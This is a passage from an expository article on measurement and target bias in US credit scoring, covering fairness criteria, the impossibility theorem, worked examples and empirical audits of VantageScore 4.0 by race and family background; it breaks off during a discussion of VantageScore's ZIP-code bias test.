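# Measurement bias in credit scores: how repayment records and unequal access to credit affect fair classification

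## How credit records become scores and lending decisions

A credit score is a number, usually between 300 and 850, that ranks people by how likely they are to fall seriously behind on a debt. Lenders in the United States use scores to decide whom to approve and what interest to charge. A statistical model calculates the score, based on how past borrowers' records related to whether they later fell behind. Measurement bias arises when the records reflect how reliably people repay less accurately for one group than for another. For example, one group's on-time payments may go unreported more often, or its late payments may more often result from bills sent to the wrong address. A lender that applies the same scoring model and cutoff to everyone can then treat equally reliable borrowers differently, even without looking at which group they belong to.

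Researchers in fair classification test whether rules that sort people, such as a rule for approving loans, treat groups alike. Most of these tests compare decisions with the outcomes in the data, so errors in those outcomes can make an unfair rule appear fair. Finding such errors requires tracing the data from its source. This section describes American institutions. Some other countries run public credit registries, and time limits on old entries also vary. A late payment can generally stay on a credit file for seven years in the United States but only three in Sweden.

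### From the lender's report to the file

Lenders, utilities and debt collectors that report accounts to a credit bureau are called furnishers. Three national bureaus (Equifax, Experian and TransUnion) keep most of the records. Gibbs, Guttman-Kenney and colleagues (2024), in *Consumer Credit Reporting Data*, describe tens of thousands of firms sending in information every month, on roughly nine in ten adults. With a few exceptions, such as federal student loans, reporting is voluntary, and a firm may report to only one bureau. The Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 requires whatever a firm does report to be accurate. Most large lenders report, but payday loans and most "buy now, pay later" loans rarely appear in the records.

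The bureau then uses a secret algorithm to match each account to a person by name, address, birth date and Social Security number. If these details are wrong or incomplete, the account can end up in someone else's file or in a "fragment", a record not linked to the person's main file. Gibbs and colleagues note that this happens more often to people who move frequently, have common names or have no Social Security number on the record.

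Ana, an invented borrower, is 27, has moved three times in four years and wants a car loan. She has had a store card since she was 20 and has always paid it on time, but the store misspelled her surname, so the card is recorded in a fragment separate from her main file. She also pays her rent on time, but her landlord doesn't report the payments. Her main file therefore contains only a three-year-old credit card and a $140 debt that a collector reported after her last phone bill went to an old address.

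Scoring software condenses the credit file into features, which fall into five families: payment history (late payments, collections, bankruptcies), amounts owed and the share of available credit in use, the length of the history, the mix of account types, and new credit, including recent inquiries from lenders. From this step on, Ana's oldest account looks three years old instead of seven, and the collection counts as bad payment history though it mostly reflects a change of address.

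### What the score predicts, and what it may not use

Building a credit-scoring model requires data on people whose later behavior is on record. FICO's *Research into Scoring More Consumers, Part 2* describes how the company, whose scores dominate American lending, uses two snapshots of the same credit file, taken 24 months apart. Its modelers draw the features from the earlier snapshot. They use the later one to class each person as a good or bad payer, based on how the person paid in between.

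Gibbs and colleagues say "bad" usually means four consecutive payments below the contractual minimum, which the industry calls 90 days past due. VantageScore 4.0, the main rival to the FICO score, predicts whether a borrower will become 90 or more days delinquent on any account within the next two years. Bakker, DeLuca and colleagues (2026), in *Credit Access in the United States*, say the FICO score has the same objective. The recorded label is $Y=1$ if the borrower's file shows no such delinquency in that window and $Y=0$ if it shows one.

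Both scores come from logit models, in which the logarithm of the odds of a good outcome is a weighted sum of the features $x$. The published score $S$ is that logarithm, stretched and shifted onto a convenient scale:

$$\log\frac{P(Y=1\mid x)}{P(Y=0\mid x)}=\beta_0+\beta^{\top}x,\qquad S=k+m\,\log\frac{P(Y=1\mid x)}{P(Y=0\mid x)}$$

The same difference in score therefore corresponds to a larger difference in risk at low scores than at high ones. Suppose that the odds of avoiding a serious delinquency are 3 to 1 at a score of 600 and double with every 50 points. The chance of a serious delinquency then rises from 2% at 800 to 8% at 700, and from 25% at 600 to 57% at 500.

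Credit scoring companies keep the weights in their formulas secret, but this may matter less than it seems. Bakker and colleagues built their own predictions of 90-day delinquency from bureau data and found broadly the same patterns across groups as with VantageScore 4.0. They take this as a sign that the patterns come from the information on credit reports rather than from one company's formula.

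Bakker and colleagues list race, income, address and age as information that the bureaus may not use in a score. According to Gibbs and colleagues, Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974, bars race, sex and other protected characteristics from scoring models, but income is missing because the bureaus have never collected verified income as part of their standard reporting. Either way, Ana's salary and bank balance do not affect her score, and the model cannot distinguish a payment she missed after a layoff from one she could easily have made.

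### Files with a score and files without one

FICO scores a credit file only if it has at least one account that is six months old or older and at least one account, possibly the same one, that a furnisher has reported on in the past six months. VantageScore 4.0 uses the same bureau data but has neither requirement. VantageScore's *Credit Scoring and Financial Inclusion* (2021) estimates that VantageScore 4.0 scores about 37 million people whom FICO does not: 24 million whose files show no activity in the past six months, 11 million who have no accounts but do have collections, inquiries or public records, and 2 million whose only accounts are less than six months old.

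FICO's reason comes from the two snapshots. Of the people who had only collections or public records on file and no earlier credit account, 18.8% showed enough repayment activity in the next 24 months for modelers to classify them. These people had probably passed some other check, such as proof of a large income, or had taken a secured card with tight limits. FICO argues that a model that extends their record to the other 81.2% would make the whole group look safer than it is. VantageScore replies that its newly scored consumers default at nearly the same rate as other people with similar scores. But default rates cover only people who had an account to default on, so this comparison probably leaves out many of the people FICO is worried about.

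FICO and VantageScore both have a commercial interest in this question, but they roughly agree on what share of newly scored people reach 620, a common lending threshold. In FICO's *Truth Squad*, a trial score without most of the minimum rules put about 33% at 620 or above. VantageScore's counts by ethnic group work out to about 35%. The companies disagree about who these people are. FICO finds that four in five of them have stopped borrowing (their median age is 71) and seldom apply for loans.

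Some people have no credit file, so no scoring model can give them a score. Kambara (2025), in *Technical correction and update to the CFPB's credit invisibles estimate*, estimates that 2.7% of American adults had no file in December 2020, and that another 9.8% had a file but no score under a widely used type of model.

### The cutoff

Each American lender sets its own minimum score, and sophisticated lenders often build their own models using bureau data. Lenders also sort borrowers into bands. On the VantageScore 4.0 scale, 300 to 600 is "subprime", 601 to 660 "near prime", 661 to 780 "prime" and anything higher "superprime".

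Mortgage lenders recently gained a choice of credit scores. For decades Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the government-sponsored companies that buy home loans from lenders, accepted only an old model known as Classic FICO. Since September 9, 2026, any approved lender may use VantageScore 4.0 instead, according to *Credit Scores*, a page from FHFA, the agency that regulates the two companies. The newer model accounted for more than 20% of mortgages securitized in October, up from 5% in September, according to company figures in Rodriguez (2026), *VantageScore captures over 20% of mortgage securitization market*. Because Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac apply one table of fees to both scores, a borrower whose two scores differ can face different loan fees depending on which score the lender uses. Baynes (2026), *FHFA clears the decks for FICO 10T implementation and Classic FICO retirement*, gives tentative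 dates of December 2027 for a pilot of a newer FICO model and September 2028 for the end of Classic FICO.

Suppose Ana's lender uses a cutoff of 620 and her score is 598. She would have scored 655 with the store card in the right file and no phone bill. The lender turns her down, so nobody will observe whether she would have repaid that car loan. Repayment data are therefore missing for rejected applicants as well as for people with no file or no score.

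Her file can still enter the training data for a later model because she keeps her credit card. Suppose the issuer adds a $95 annual fee, the statements go to an old address, and Ana misses four due dates before she finds out and pays. The issuer reports the account as 90 days late, so she is labeled a bad payer, $Y=0$, in the training data. Suppose too that she would have made every payment on the car. The intended target $Y^*$, what the lender wanted to know, is then 1, so the label is wrong. If such errors affect one group more than another, the result is target bias.

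### Five criteria for treating groups alike

To state the fairness criteria, let $G$ be a person's group, with values $a$ and $b$, and let $D=1$ mean that the lender approves. For simplicity, let $S$ be the score rescaled to a probability of repayment, so that 0.9 means a 90% chance of no serious delinquency. Suppose 100 people from each group apply, only two scores are possible, and the lender approves everyone who scores 0.9.

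| | Score 0.9, repays | Score 0.9, delinquent | Score 0.5, repays | Score 0.5, delinquent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group a | 72 | 8 | 10 | 10 |
| Group b | 36 | 4 | 30 | 30 |

Calibration means that people with the same score have the same recorded delinquency rate whatever their group. For every score $s$,

$$P(Y=0\mid S=s,G=a)=P(Y=0\mid S=s,G=b).$$

The hypothetical lender passes the test because, in both groups, one in ten applicants with a score of 0.9 become delinquent, as do one in two with a score of 0.5.

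Balance turns the condition around and starts from the outcome. People who later repay should have the same average score in both groups, and so should people who do not. For $y=0$ and $y=1$,

$$E[S\mid Y=y,G=a]=E[S\mid Y=y,G=b].$$

Borrowers who repay have an average score of 0.85 in group a and 0.72 in group b, so a reliable borrower from group b tends to look riskier to the lender than one from group a.

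The other three criteria are about decisions. Demographic parity asks for equal approval rates and ignores repayment altogether:

$$P(D=1\mid G=a)=P(D=1\mid G=b).$$

The lender approves 80 applicants from one group and 40 from the other, and so fails again.

Equal opportunity asks for equal approval rates among those who repay:

$$P(D=1\mid Y=1,G=a)=P(D=1\mid Y=1,G=b).$$

In group a the lender approves 72 of the 82 repayers, or 88%. In group b it approves 36 of 66, or 55%.

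Equalized odds adds the same demand for those who become delinquent:

$$P(D=1\mid Y=y,G=a)=P(D=1\mid Y=y,G=b)\quad\text{for } y=0 \text{ and } y=1.$$

The lender approves a larger share of future delinquents in group a (8 of 18, or 44%) than in group b (4 of 34, or 12%).

All of these formulas except demographic parity contain $Y$, the label in the file, and none contains $Y^*$. An auditor who checks equal opportunity with bureau data looks only at people recorded as repayers, which would exclude Ana.

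### Why they conflict

The lender in the table did nothing unusual in using a calibrated score and one cutoff for everybody, but still failed the other four tests. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* that calibration and balance can both hold only if the two groups have the same rate of good outcomes or if prediction is perfect.

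The reason fits in a few lines. Let $\mu$ be the share of a group that repays, and let $x_1$ and $x_0$ be the average scores of its repayers and its delinquents. If a score of 0.9 really means 90% in each group, the average score in the group must equal $\mu$. That average is also $\mu x_1+(1-\mu)x_0$, and setting the two equal gives

$$(1-\mu)\,x_0=\mu\,(1-x_1).$$

Balance requires both groups to have the same $x_0$ and $x_1$. If $\mu$ differs between the groups, the equation holds for both only when $x_0=0$ and $x_1=1$, which means the score separates repayers from delinquents perfectly.

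Demographic parity and equalized odds conflict in a similar way. A group's approval rate is $\mu t+(1-\mu)f$, where $\mu$ is the share of the group that repays, $t$ is the approval rate among repayers, and $f$ is the rate among delinquents. If two groups have the same $t$ and $f$, as equalized odds requires, but different $\mu$, their approval rates match only when $t=f$, which means approving future delinquents as readily as repayers. Even a perfect predictor, with $t=1$ and $f=0$, would approve the two groups at different rates.

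Kleinberg and colleagues also showed that a score can roughly meet both conditions only if the groups have roughly equal rates or prediction is nearly perfect. This holds however the scores are produced, so it applies to a loan officer's estimates as much as to a logit model. They do not recommend which criterion to relax.

Bakker and colleagues find that by age 30, 73% of Black Americans and 36% of White Americans have a delinquency of 90 days or more on their credit report. These are recorded delinquencies, and the theorem applies to whatever label is used for $Y$, even if that label is wrong.

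## Biased scores and biased targets

Suppose a lender finds that applicants from one group have more recorded delinquencies than applicants from another group with the same scores. This gap can have several causes. As before, $Y^*$ is whether a person would repay the loan, $Y$ is what the credit file shows, $X$ is the features, $S$ is the score, and $G$ is the group, which from here on is either A or B.

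Score bias means that $S$ predicts $Y$ less accurately for one group, or consistently overestimates or underestimates $Y$ for that group, in which case it fails calibration. Score bias can arise when modelers fit the weights mostly to data on people from group A, and a feature such as a short credit history is associated with different behavior in group B.

The records may be at fault instead. Target bias means that $Y$ departs from $Y^*$ more often, or in another direction, for one group. For people who would repay, that means

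$$P(Y=0\mid Y^*=1,G=A)\neq P(Y=0\mid Y^*=1,G=B).$$

A matching condition covers defaulters who look like good payers on file, for example because nobody reported the debt.

The gap may also be real. If employers and banks shut out the parents of people in B, their children may have smaller savings today and miss more payments. The file then records the children's behavior correctly, $Y=Y^*$, and the gap is historical bias. Historical bias and score bias often occur together. For example, scores leave out income, so a score can underestimate delinquencies in a group whose incomes are lower because of past discrimination.

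*Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* (2020) calls target bias "target variable bias" and gives "differential outcome measurement bias" as the term in statistics and epidemiology.

### A label is a measurement

Researchers cannot directly observe some of the things they want to know about people, such as socioeconomic status. In *Measurement and Fairness*, Jacobs and Wallach (2019) use the social science term "construct" for such a thing and call the method of measuring it from observable data an "operationalization", which relies on assumptions. They argue that many unfair systems result from an unchecked mismatch between the construct and its operationalization.

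In credit scoring, the construct is whether an applicant would repay a particular loan. The recorded label operationalizes this as two years without a serious delinquency on any account. Using this label means assuming that furnishers report the accounts, that the bureau matches them to the right person, that trouble repaying one debt predicts trouble repaying another, and that people pay late because they cannot or will not pay.

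Random measurement errors are harmless on average, but errors can also depend on the group. In Jacobs and Wallach's example of height, the errors cancel out if someone measures a person many times with a good ruler. On dating websites, however, men overstate their height more often than women and by more, so collecting more profiles doesn't remove the error. Likewise, a credit bureau with 200 million files can have the same target bias as one with 2,000.

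Jacobs and Wallach recommend several checks. Test-retest reliability is whether a measurement stays the same when the thing it measures hasn't changed. Ana's score would rise from 598 to 655 if the bureau found her store card and removed the phone bill, even though her habits would be the same. Convergent validity is agreement with other measures of the same construct. Agreement is weak evidence when the measures could share a flaw, so a match between FICO and VantageScore, which both draw on bureau files, does little to show that the files are right. Predictive validity is whether the measurement correlates with related facts that weren't used to build it.

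Target bias can come from a false entry or from a poor choice of label. The entry showing Ana's credit card payment as 90 days late is true, but treating it as evidence about the car loan is a mistake.

### Two identical groups

Suppose that groups A and B each have 1,000 applicants, of whom 800 would repay. In each group, the score puts 640 repayers and 40 defaulters in a high band, and 160 repayers and 160 defaulters in a low band. A's repayment records are accurate, but 10% of B's repayers have a false delinquency on file, 64 of them in the high band and 16 in the low band.

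| | High band: repaid | High band: delinquent | High band: default rate | Low band: repaid | Low band: delinquent | Low band: default rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, true and recorded | 640 | 40 | 5.9% | 160 | 160 | 50% |
| Group B, true | 640 | 40 | 5.9% | 160 | 160 | 50% |
| Group B, recorded | 576 | 104 | 15.3% | 144 | 176 | 55% |

An auditor with only the credit files sees the top and bottom rows. In the high band, people from B have 2.6 times as many recorded delinquencies as people from A with the same score. The gap in the low band is smaller but in the same direction. Audits of real scores compare groups in this way, and here an auditor would naturally conclude that the score overstates the creditworthiness of people from B.

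Suppose the lender approves everyone in the high band. The approval rate is 68% in both groups, so demographic parity holds. Equal opportunity also holds on the records, because the lender approves 80% of recorded repayers in each group (640 of 800 in A and 576 of 720 in B). But it approves 37% of recorded delinquents in B (104 of 280) and only 20% in A (40 of 200). The auditor will report that the lender fails calibration and equalized odds, both to B's advantage. Measured against $Y^*$, the lender meets all four criteria, and balance as well.

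Suppose the lender responds to the audit by lowering B's scores until they match the recorded delinquency rates. The auditor will then find that the score is calibrated. But the change has biased the score against people in B, because the 640 reliable people in B's high band now look 2.6 times as risky as equally reliable people in A.

### Why the records cannot settle it

A cleverer audit would not help, because every test the auditor can run is a calculation on $X$, $S$, $G$ and $Y$. Any set of files is consistent with every entry being correct, so that $Y^*=Y$ for everyone, since this assumption changes none of the four quantities. The auditor would therefore have the same data whether B had 80 false entries or 80 more real defaults, and any test would give the same result in both cases. More data would only make the estimate of 15.3% more precise.

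The auditor can't resolve this by looking at the features. Many people in B who are marked delinquent may have otherwise clean files, which we would expect if the delinquency entries were false, but also if people in B lost their jobs more often.

The records do put limits on the error, if the auditor is willing to make assumptions. Let $\varepsilon$ be the share of B's repayers with a false delinquency, and suppose that it is the same in both bands and that the files contain no other errors. If a share $r$ of a band has a good record, then the share who would really repay is

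$$P(Y^*=1\mid \text{band},G=B)=\frac{r}{1-\varepsilon}.$$

In B's high band, $r$ is 576 out of 680, or 84.7%. With $\varepsilon=0$, the true default rate is the recorded 15.3%. With $\varepsilon=10\%$, it is 5.9%, the same as in A. The largest possible $\varepsilon$ is 15.3%, at which everyone in the high band would repay and 47% of the low band would default. The same files are compatible with B being riskier than A, equally risky or safer. If the files also miss some real defaults in B, the group could be riskier than it looks.

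Modelers run into the same obstacle when they try to correct for the error during training. In *ProbLog4Fairness*, Adriaensen, Van Praet and colleagues (2025) have the modeler specify how errors enter the data, for instance that bias leads to the rejection of 10% of the people in poor neighborhoods who could repay. A classifier then learns to predict what the labels would have been without the error. But the modeler has to supply the error rates. If the program estimates them together with the classifier, several combinations of rates and classifier fit the data equally well, and some may include a biased classifier. Adriaensen and colleagues therefore get the rates from knowledge of the field or from a small subset of people for whom they have both the biased and the correct label.

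### Real and false gaps in simulated loans

Researchers can compare historical bias and target bias in simulations, where borrowers' true creditworthiness is known. Baumann (2025), in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning*, describes two simulations of a bank that observes lower repayment rates among women than among men. They first appeared in *Bias on Demand*, by Baumann, Castelnovo and colleagues (2023). In the simulation of historical bias, the gap is real and results from structural discrimination. In the simulation of target bias, women and men are equally creditworthy, but bank clerks are more lenient with men about deadlines, so more men end up with a good record.

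Each simulated person has a salary $R$ and lives in a city zone $Q$, and neither depends on gender. Let $W$ be 1 for women and 0 for men. An underlying ability to repay, $Z$, determines the true outcome, and a distorted version of it, $Z'$, determines the recorded one:

$$Z=\alpha_R R-\alpha_Q Q-\beta_h W+\text{noise},\qquad Z'=Z-\beta_m W+\text{noise}.$$

A person repays if $Z$ is above a threshold, and has a good record if $Z'$ is. The number $\beta_h$ sets the strength of the historical bias and $\beta_m$ that of the measurement bias. Putting the first equation into the second gives

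$$Z'=\alpha_R R-\alpha_Q Q-(\beta_h+\beta_m)W+\text{noise}.$$

The bank's records depend only on the sum $\beta_h+\beta_m$. With enough data the bank could estimate that sum well, but it could not tell how much of it comes from past discrimination and how much from lenient clerks.

Baumann could measure the damage because the true outcomes are available in the simulation. When the clerks favored men, a model trained on the recorded labels became steadily less accurate about true repayment as $\beta_m$ grew. Its scores remained calibrated against the records but increasingly underestimated how many women would repay. The two simulations also responded differently to the same fairness corrections. These results are evidence that such effects can happen, but not of how often they do. The distortion is also likely to be simpler than real ones. It mislabels women whose ability to repay is only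 a little above the threshold, whereas the errors in the two-group example affect repayers at random.

Even if an analyst could establish that a gap is real, people could disagree about whether to call it bias. Baumann and colleagues describe three views. The first, "what you see is what you get", is that measured differences are real and are legitimate grounds for treating people differently. The second, "we are all equal", is that groups do not differ in the qualities that matter, so any measured difference must come from faulty measurement. The third is that the data correctly show differences between groups today, but that the groups began with equal potential and unfair treatment caused the differences. Only someone who holds the third view, or one like it, has reason to speak of historical bias.

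Historical bias isn't a measurement problem for a lender who only wants to predict who will repay. It still matters for the lending decision, because using an accurate score will pass the effects of past discrimination on to the next generation of borrowers. Bakker and colleagues found a racial gap in recorded delinquencies, which could reflect any mixture of real hardship and faulty records.

### What outside information can add

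To separate a false record from a real difference, an auditor needs information that does not come from the credit file.

An auditor could check the credit records against a second outcome that should correlate with $Y^*$ but is recorded separately, such as rent payments in a landlord's ledger. If people from A and B with the same recorded risk pay their rent equally reliably, that is some evidence that the credit records are accurate. If people from B pay more reliably, the records are probably flawed.

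The best-known case of a biased target comes from American health care, where data on a second outcome exposed the bias. Hospitals use risk scores to choose patients for programs that give extra help to people with complex needs. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, studied a widely used score that predicted the next year's medical costs as a stand-in for need. They had data on 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large hospital. The score looked fair when judged by costs, since at the median score Black patients cost $5,147 in the following year and White patients $4,995. But the researchers also had diagnoses and laboratory results. At the score that led to automatic enrollment, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average and White patients 3.8. Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than White patients with the same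 number of chronic illnesses, which the researchers attributed to unequal access to care and to how the health system treats Black patients. The score therefore understated Black patients' needs even though it predicted costs accurately. Enrolling sicker Black patients in place of healthier White ones until the gap closed would have raised the Black share of those automatically enrolled from 17.7% to 46.5%. The researchers also trained new models that differed only in the label, and Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the label was cost and 26.7% when it was chronic conditions. An earlier summary, *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm that Guides Health Decisions* (2019), attributes the bias to the choice of label and not to its measurement.

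This worked because a blood test measures illness independently of medical bills. A second outcome is much less useful if it shares the errors of the first. Another debt collector's records would be a bad choice for Ana, since its letters would also go to her old address and not reach her.

An auditor can also check the records themselves, by drawing a random sample of entries and comparing them with lenders' ledgers, bank statements and borrowers' receipts. In the two-group example, 64 of the 104 delinquencies in B's high band are false, so a sample of 20 would turn up about 12 false entries, and a sample from A would turn up none. The auditor could then estimate $\varepsilon$ and correct the default rates. The sample should also include people with clean records, because an unreported default leaves no entry to check. But this method finds only errors in the records. Someone who checked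 Ana's credit card account would confirm that she paid late, and would learn nothing about the car loan. Similarly, a check of hospital bills would not have exposed the bias in the health score, because the bills were accurate.

A lender could address both kinds of error with an experiment, making the same loan on the same terms to randomly chosen applicants from both groups and tracking the payments in its own books. If the records were right, 15.3% of B's high-band borrowers would default, against 5.9% of A's. If the groups were identical, the rates would be about the same. About 170 borrowers from each group would be enough to detect a difference of that size four times out of five, at the usual 5% significance level. The lender would have to avoid repeating the old error by mailing statements to outdated addresses or giving one group more time. The experiment would be expensive in the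 low band, because about half of the borrowers would default.

### A test for scores that track the wrong thing

A score could also predict something it should not, such as race, better than it predicts repayment. Jacobs and Wallach say a measure has discriminant validity when it doesn't pick up constructs it isn't meant to capture. In *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms*, Coston (2026) turns this requirement into a statistical test. The test needs no data on $Y^*$, only a recorded outcome that is an acceptable stand-in for it (the permissible proxy) and one that the score should not predict (the impermissible proxy).

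The analyst begins by converting the score into a probability for each proxy, fitting a separate logistic curve for each one on data set aside for this purpose. The next step is to compute, for each person, how far off each probability was. A common measure is log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to what turned out to be true, which is largest for confident mistakes. For person $i$, the difference is

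$$\Delta_i=L_i^{\text{impermissible}}-L_i^{\text{permissible}}.$$

The null hypothesis is that the average of $\Delta_i$ is zero or less, meaning that the score predicts the impermissible proxy at least as well as the permissible one. The analyst tries to reject it with a signed-rank test, which uses the signs of the differences and the order of their sizes. If there are several permissible proxies, the analyst ranks the losses within each person and tests whether the impermissible proxy tends to rank worst.

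Rejecting the null hypothesis is evidence that the score has discriminant validity. Failing to reject it is inconclusive, because the score may lack discriminant validity or the sample may be too small. Coston recommends first collecting more data and, if the result persists, reconsidering what the model is supposed to predict.

Coston tried the test on a model that uses admission test scores and college grades to predict whether law students' first-year grades will be above the median. The permissible proxies were first-year grades, overall grades and passing the bar exam. The model passed for gender but not for race. For 91% of the students, it predicted race better than any of the three proxies. A version trained to hide race also failed. Coston also tested COMPAS, a risk score for criminal defendants, with re-arrest within two years as the permissible proxy. The test did not establish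 discriminant validity for either race or being under 25, although race narrowly missed the threshold, with a p-value of 0.0255 against a limit of 0.025.

The law school result for race is weaker evidence than it seems, because log loss also depends on how lopsided an outcome is. In these data, 93% of the students are White. After the fitting step, a score with no information would give every student a 93% chance of being White, and its average loss would be about 0.25. For an outcome that splits students in half, such as above-median grades, its loss would be 0.69. The score would therefore appear to predict race much better than it predicts grades. Coston fits separate curves to remove the effect of different base rates, but this part of the effect remains. A measure that does not depend on the split gives better support for the worry that the model predicts race better than grades. For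 a randomly chosen White student and non-White student, the model gives the White student the higher score 89% of the time. The equivalent figure for first-year grades is 63%.

For credit scores, a bigger limit is that the permissible proxy may itself be wrong. In the two-group example, half of the people in each band are from A and half from B, so the score gives no information about group, and its loss for predicting group is 0.69. Its loss for predicting recorded delinquency is about 0.45, and with 2,000 applicants it passes the test easily, despite the 80 false entries. It would pass just as easily if those 80 people had really defaulted. Coston acknowledges this limit and notes that a model could pass by predicting re-arrest well even if re-arrest is a poor measure of crime. The COMPAS data also leave out defendants who stayed in jail and had no chance to reoffend, much as repayment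 data leave out people who never got a loan.

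## Tests of real scores against recorded delinquencies

To test a score for calibration or balance, an auditor needs each person's score, what their credit file showed a few years later, and which group they belong to. Credit bureaus hold the first two but not race or family background, and federal law generally stops lenders from asking about race except on mortgage applications. Researchers have to get that information elsewhere, and much of the disagreement over whether American credit scores are biased results from their use of different sources.

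### Linking credit files to the census

Bakker and colleagues have the most complete data so far. They used scrambled Social Security numbers to link one bureau's files to census records, Census Bureau surveys and federal tax returns for more than 25 million people. They took each person's race from a census form, as reported by that person or someone in their household. They measured parental income as the average household income on the parents' tax returns over the years when the child was 13 to 17.

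The main sample covers people born between 1978 and 1985 who could be linked to their parents. A second sample is a random 1% of people of all ages. For both, the bureau supplied a snapshot of each person's credit file every four years from June 2004 to June 2020, along with their VantageScore 4.0. The samples leave out people the census missed and people whose census records could not be linked to other data (7% to 10% of records). These people probably have less stable addresses than most, so their credit files may also contain more errors.

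The first column of the table gives average scores in 2020 for people of all ages. The other columns cover people born between 1978 and 1985, and compare their scores in 2016 with what their files showed by 2020.

| Group | Average score, 2020 | Seriously delinquent by 2020, among those who scored 650 in 2016 | Average 2016 score, no serious delinquency by 2020 | Average 2016 score, serious delinquency by 2020 |
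|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 746 | 39% | 752 | 617 |
| White | 719 | 47% | 735 | 591 |
| Hispanic | 670 | 52% | 699 | 582 |
| Black | 621 | 61% | 660 | 552 |

The gap between average White and Black credit scores barely narrows with age, from 95 points at 25 to 92 at 60. The gap by family background is about as large. Among people aged 35 to 42, those with parents in the bottom fifth of incomes average 630, and those with parents in the top fifth average 740. Neither gap accounts for the other, since Black adults with parents at the 90th percentile of income score about the same as White adults with parents at the 25th. Men and women have nearly identical scores.

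Bakker and colleagues also tested which features explained the gap by reweighting the Black sample so that its mix of credit histories matched the White one, adding one set of features at a time. Recorded delinquencies explained most of the gap. Being an authorized user on someone else's credit card, which many young people get through their parents, explained at most 12% of it in 2008, and the age and type of a person's first account explained about 1%.

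### Same score, different delinquency rates

VantageScore 4.0 fails the calibration test. Among people who scored 650 in 2016, 61% of Black people had a serious delinquency in the next four years, compared with 47% of White people and 39% of Asian people. A lender that relied on the score alone would expect too few delinquencies among Black borrowers and too many among Asian borrowers.

People from poorer or less educated families also become delinquent more often than others with the same score. At a score of 650, 54% of people from the bottom fifth of parental incomes became seriously delinquent, compared with 43% from the top fifth. The rate was 53% for people whose parents did not finish high school and 43% for those with a parent who finished college. People who grew up in counties where borrowers often fall behind also become delinquent more often than their scores imply, by a similar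 margin.

The score predicts delinquency over two years and the test covers four, which could distort the comparison. Bakker and colleagues got similar results with other time windows and with milder definitions of delinquency. The racial gap also appears among people who had no late payments on file in 2016. Bakker and colleagues estimate that if a score could use the information that race adds, while repayment stayed the same, the gap between average Black and White scores would grow from about 100 points to about 130.

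The racial gap in calibration is largest among people in their early to mid twenties. The researchers measured it by regressing later delinquency on score and race separately for each age. They report that Black 25-year-olds are 23% more likely to become delinquent than White 25-year-olds with the same score. This figure is a coefficient from a linear regression with a yes-or-no outcome, so it probably means 23 percentage points. The gap falls until about age 30 and then stays roughly constant. A 25-year-old's credit file contains few past payments to base a score on, and as more accumulate, the score captures some of what race and family background would have predicted.

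Bakker and colleagues' own formula gave much the same pattern, but this is weak evidence that the problem extends beyond VantageScore. The formula takes the VantageScore as an input and adds loan balances (*Online Appendix*), so it probably behaves much like the original.

### Same record, different scores

The balance test compares the earlier credit scores of people who had the same repayment outcome. Among people with no serious delinquency between 2016 and 2020, Black people had scored 75 points lower than White people at the start, and Hispanic people 36 points lower. Among people who did become delinquent, the gaps were 39 points for Black people and 9 points for Hispanic people. By this test, the score is biased against Black and Hispanic borrowers.

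The gap can cost reliable payers money. White people who avoided serious delinquency had an average score of 735, well inside the "prime" band. Black people who avoided it averaged 660, the top of "near prime". Bakker and colleagues, in the July 2025 version of their paper, report average interest rates on new-car loans of 6.87% for prime borrowers and 9.83% for near-prime borrowers. On a five-year, $20,000 loan, the difference is $28 a month, or about $1,700 in total.

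Some people who avoided a serious delinquency after 2016 had fallen behind before then, and their lower scores partly reflect that. A stricter comparison includes only people with no late payment at all between 1997 and 2020. Horwich (2026), in *Why do some people pay loans on time?*, reports that at age 25, Black people in this group scored more than 30 points below White people, Hispanic people scored 13 points below, and Asian people scored 10 points above. The gap between Black and White people shrinks by more than half by middle age. At 35, in the July 2025 version, the averages are 773 for Black people and 788 for White people.

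Since these people all paid on time, their scores must differ because of other features, such as how much of their available credit they use and how old their accounts are. Authorized-user accounts probably contribute to the difference, because Black and Hispanic people were half as likely as White people to have one. Still, the comparison uses information that no lender had, since a lender looking at a clean file in 2012 couldn't tell whether it would stay clean until 2020.

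### How one score can fail both tests

The same score can be both too generous to a group and too harsh on it. Suppose groups A and B each have 120 borrowers, every record is correct, and only two scores are possible.

| | Score 700: repaid | Score 700: delinquent | Score 600: repaid | Score 600: delinquent | Average score of repayers | Average score of delinquents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
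| Group A | 80 | 10 | 20 | 10 | 680 | 650 |
| Group B | 40 | 10 | 35 | 35 | 653 | 622 |

Among borrowers who score 700, 20% of group B become delinquent, compared with 11% of group A. Among those who score 600, the rates are 50% and 33%. The score is therefore too generous to B by the calibration test, which compares delinquency rates at the same score. However, it is too harsh on B by the balance test, which compares the average scores of borrowers who repay. Of these borrowers, 35 of 75 in B score 600, compared with 20 of 100 in A, so B's average is 27 points lower.

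Adjusting the scores to pass one test makes them fail the other by more. In group A the odds of repaying are 2 to 1 at a score of 600 and 8 to 1 at 700, so they double every 50 points. In group B they are 1 to 1 and 4 to 1, half of A's at each score. Taking 50 points off everyone in B would therefore calibrate the score, but would widen the gap between the two groups' repayers from 27 points to 77. Adding 27 points to everyone in B would close that gap, but B's odds would then be about a third of A's at the same score instead of half. Any adjustment between those two leaves a score that fails both tests, in opposite directions, as VantageScore 4.0 does.

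By the theorem of Kleinberg and colleagues, no adjustment could pass both tests here, though a score could pass one of them.

### The ZIP-code dispute

The company VantageScore says its score has no such bias, but its definition of bias covers only calibration. VantageScore (2023) calls its results "conclusive evidence" of equal treatment.

VantageScore's *Testing Credit Scoring Models for Statistical Bias* (2018) compares default rates for Black and Hispanic consumers with the rate for the whole population, on credit cards and first mortgages. VantageScore had no data on anyone's race, so it used census data for each person's ZIP code instead. It divided scores into 17 bands, most of them 20 points wide, and for each band calculated a chi-square statistic, which measures how large a difference is relative to the variation expected by chance. A value above 8.844 in any band would have counted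 as bias. The highest was 8.307, for Black consumers with credit cards and scores from 741 to 760.

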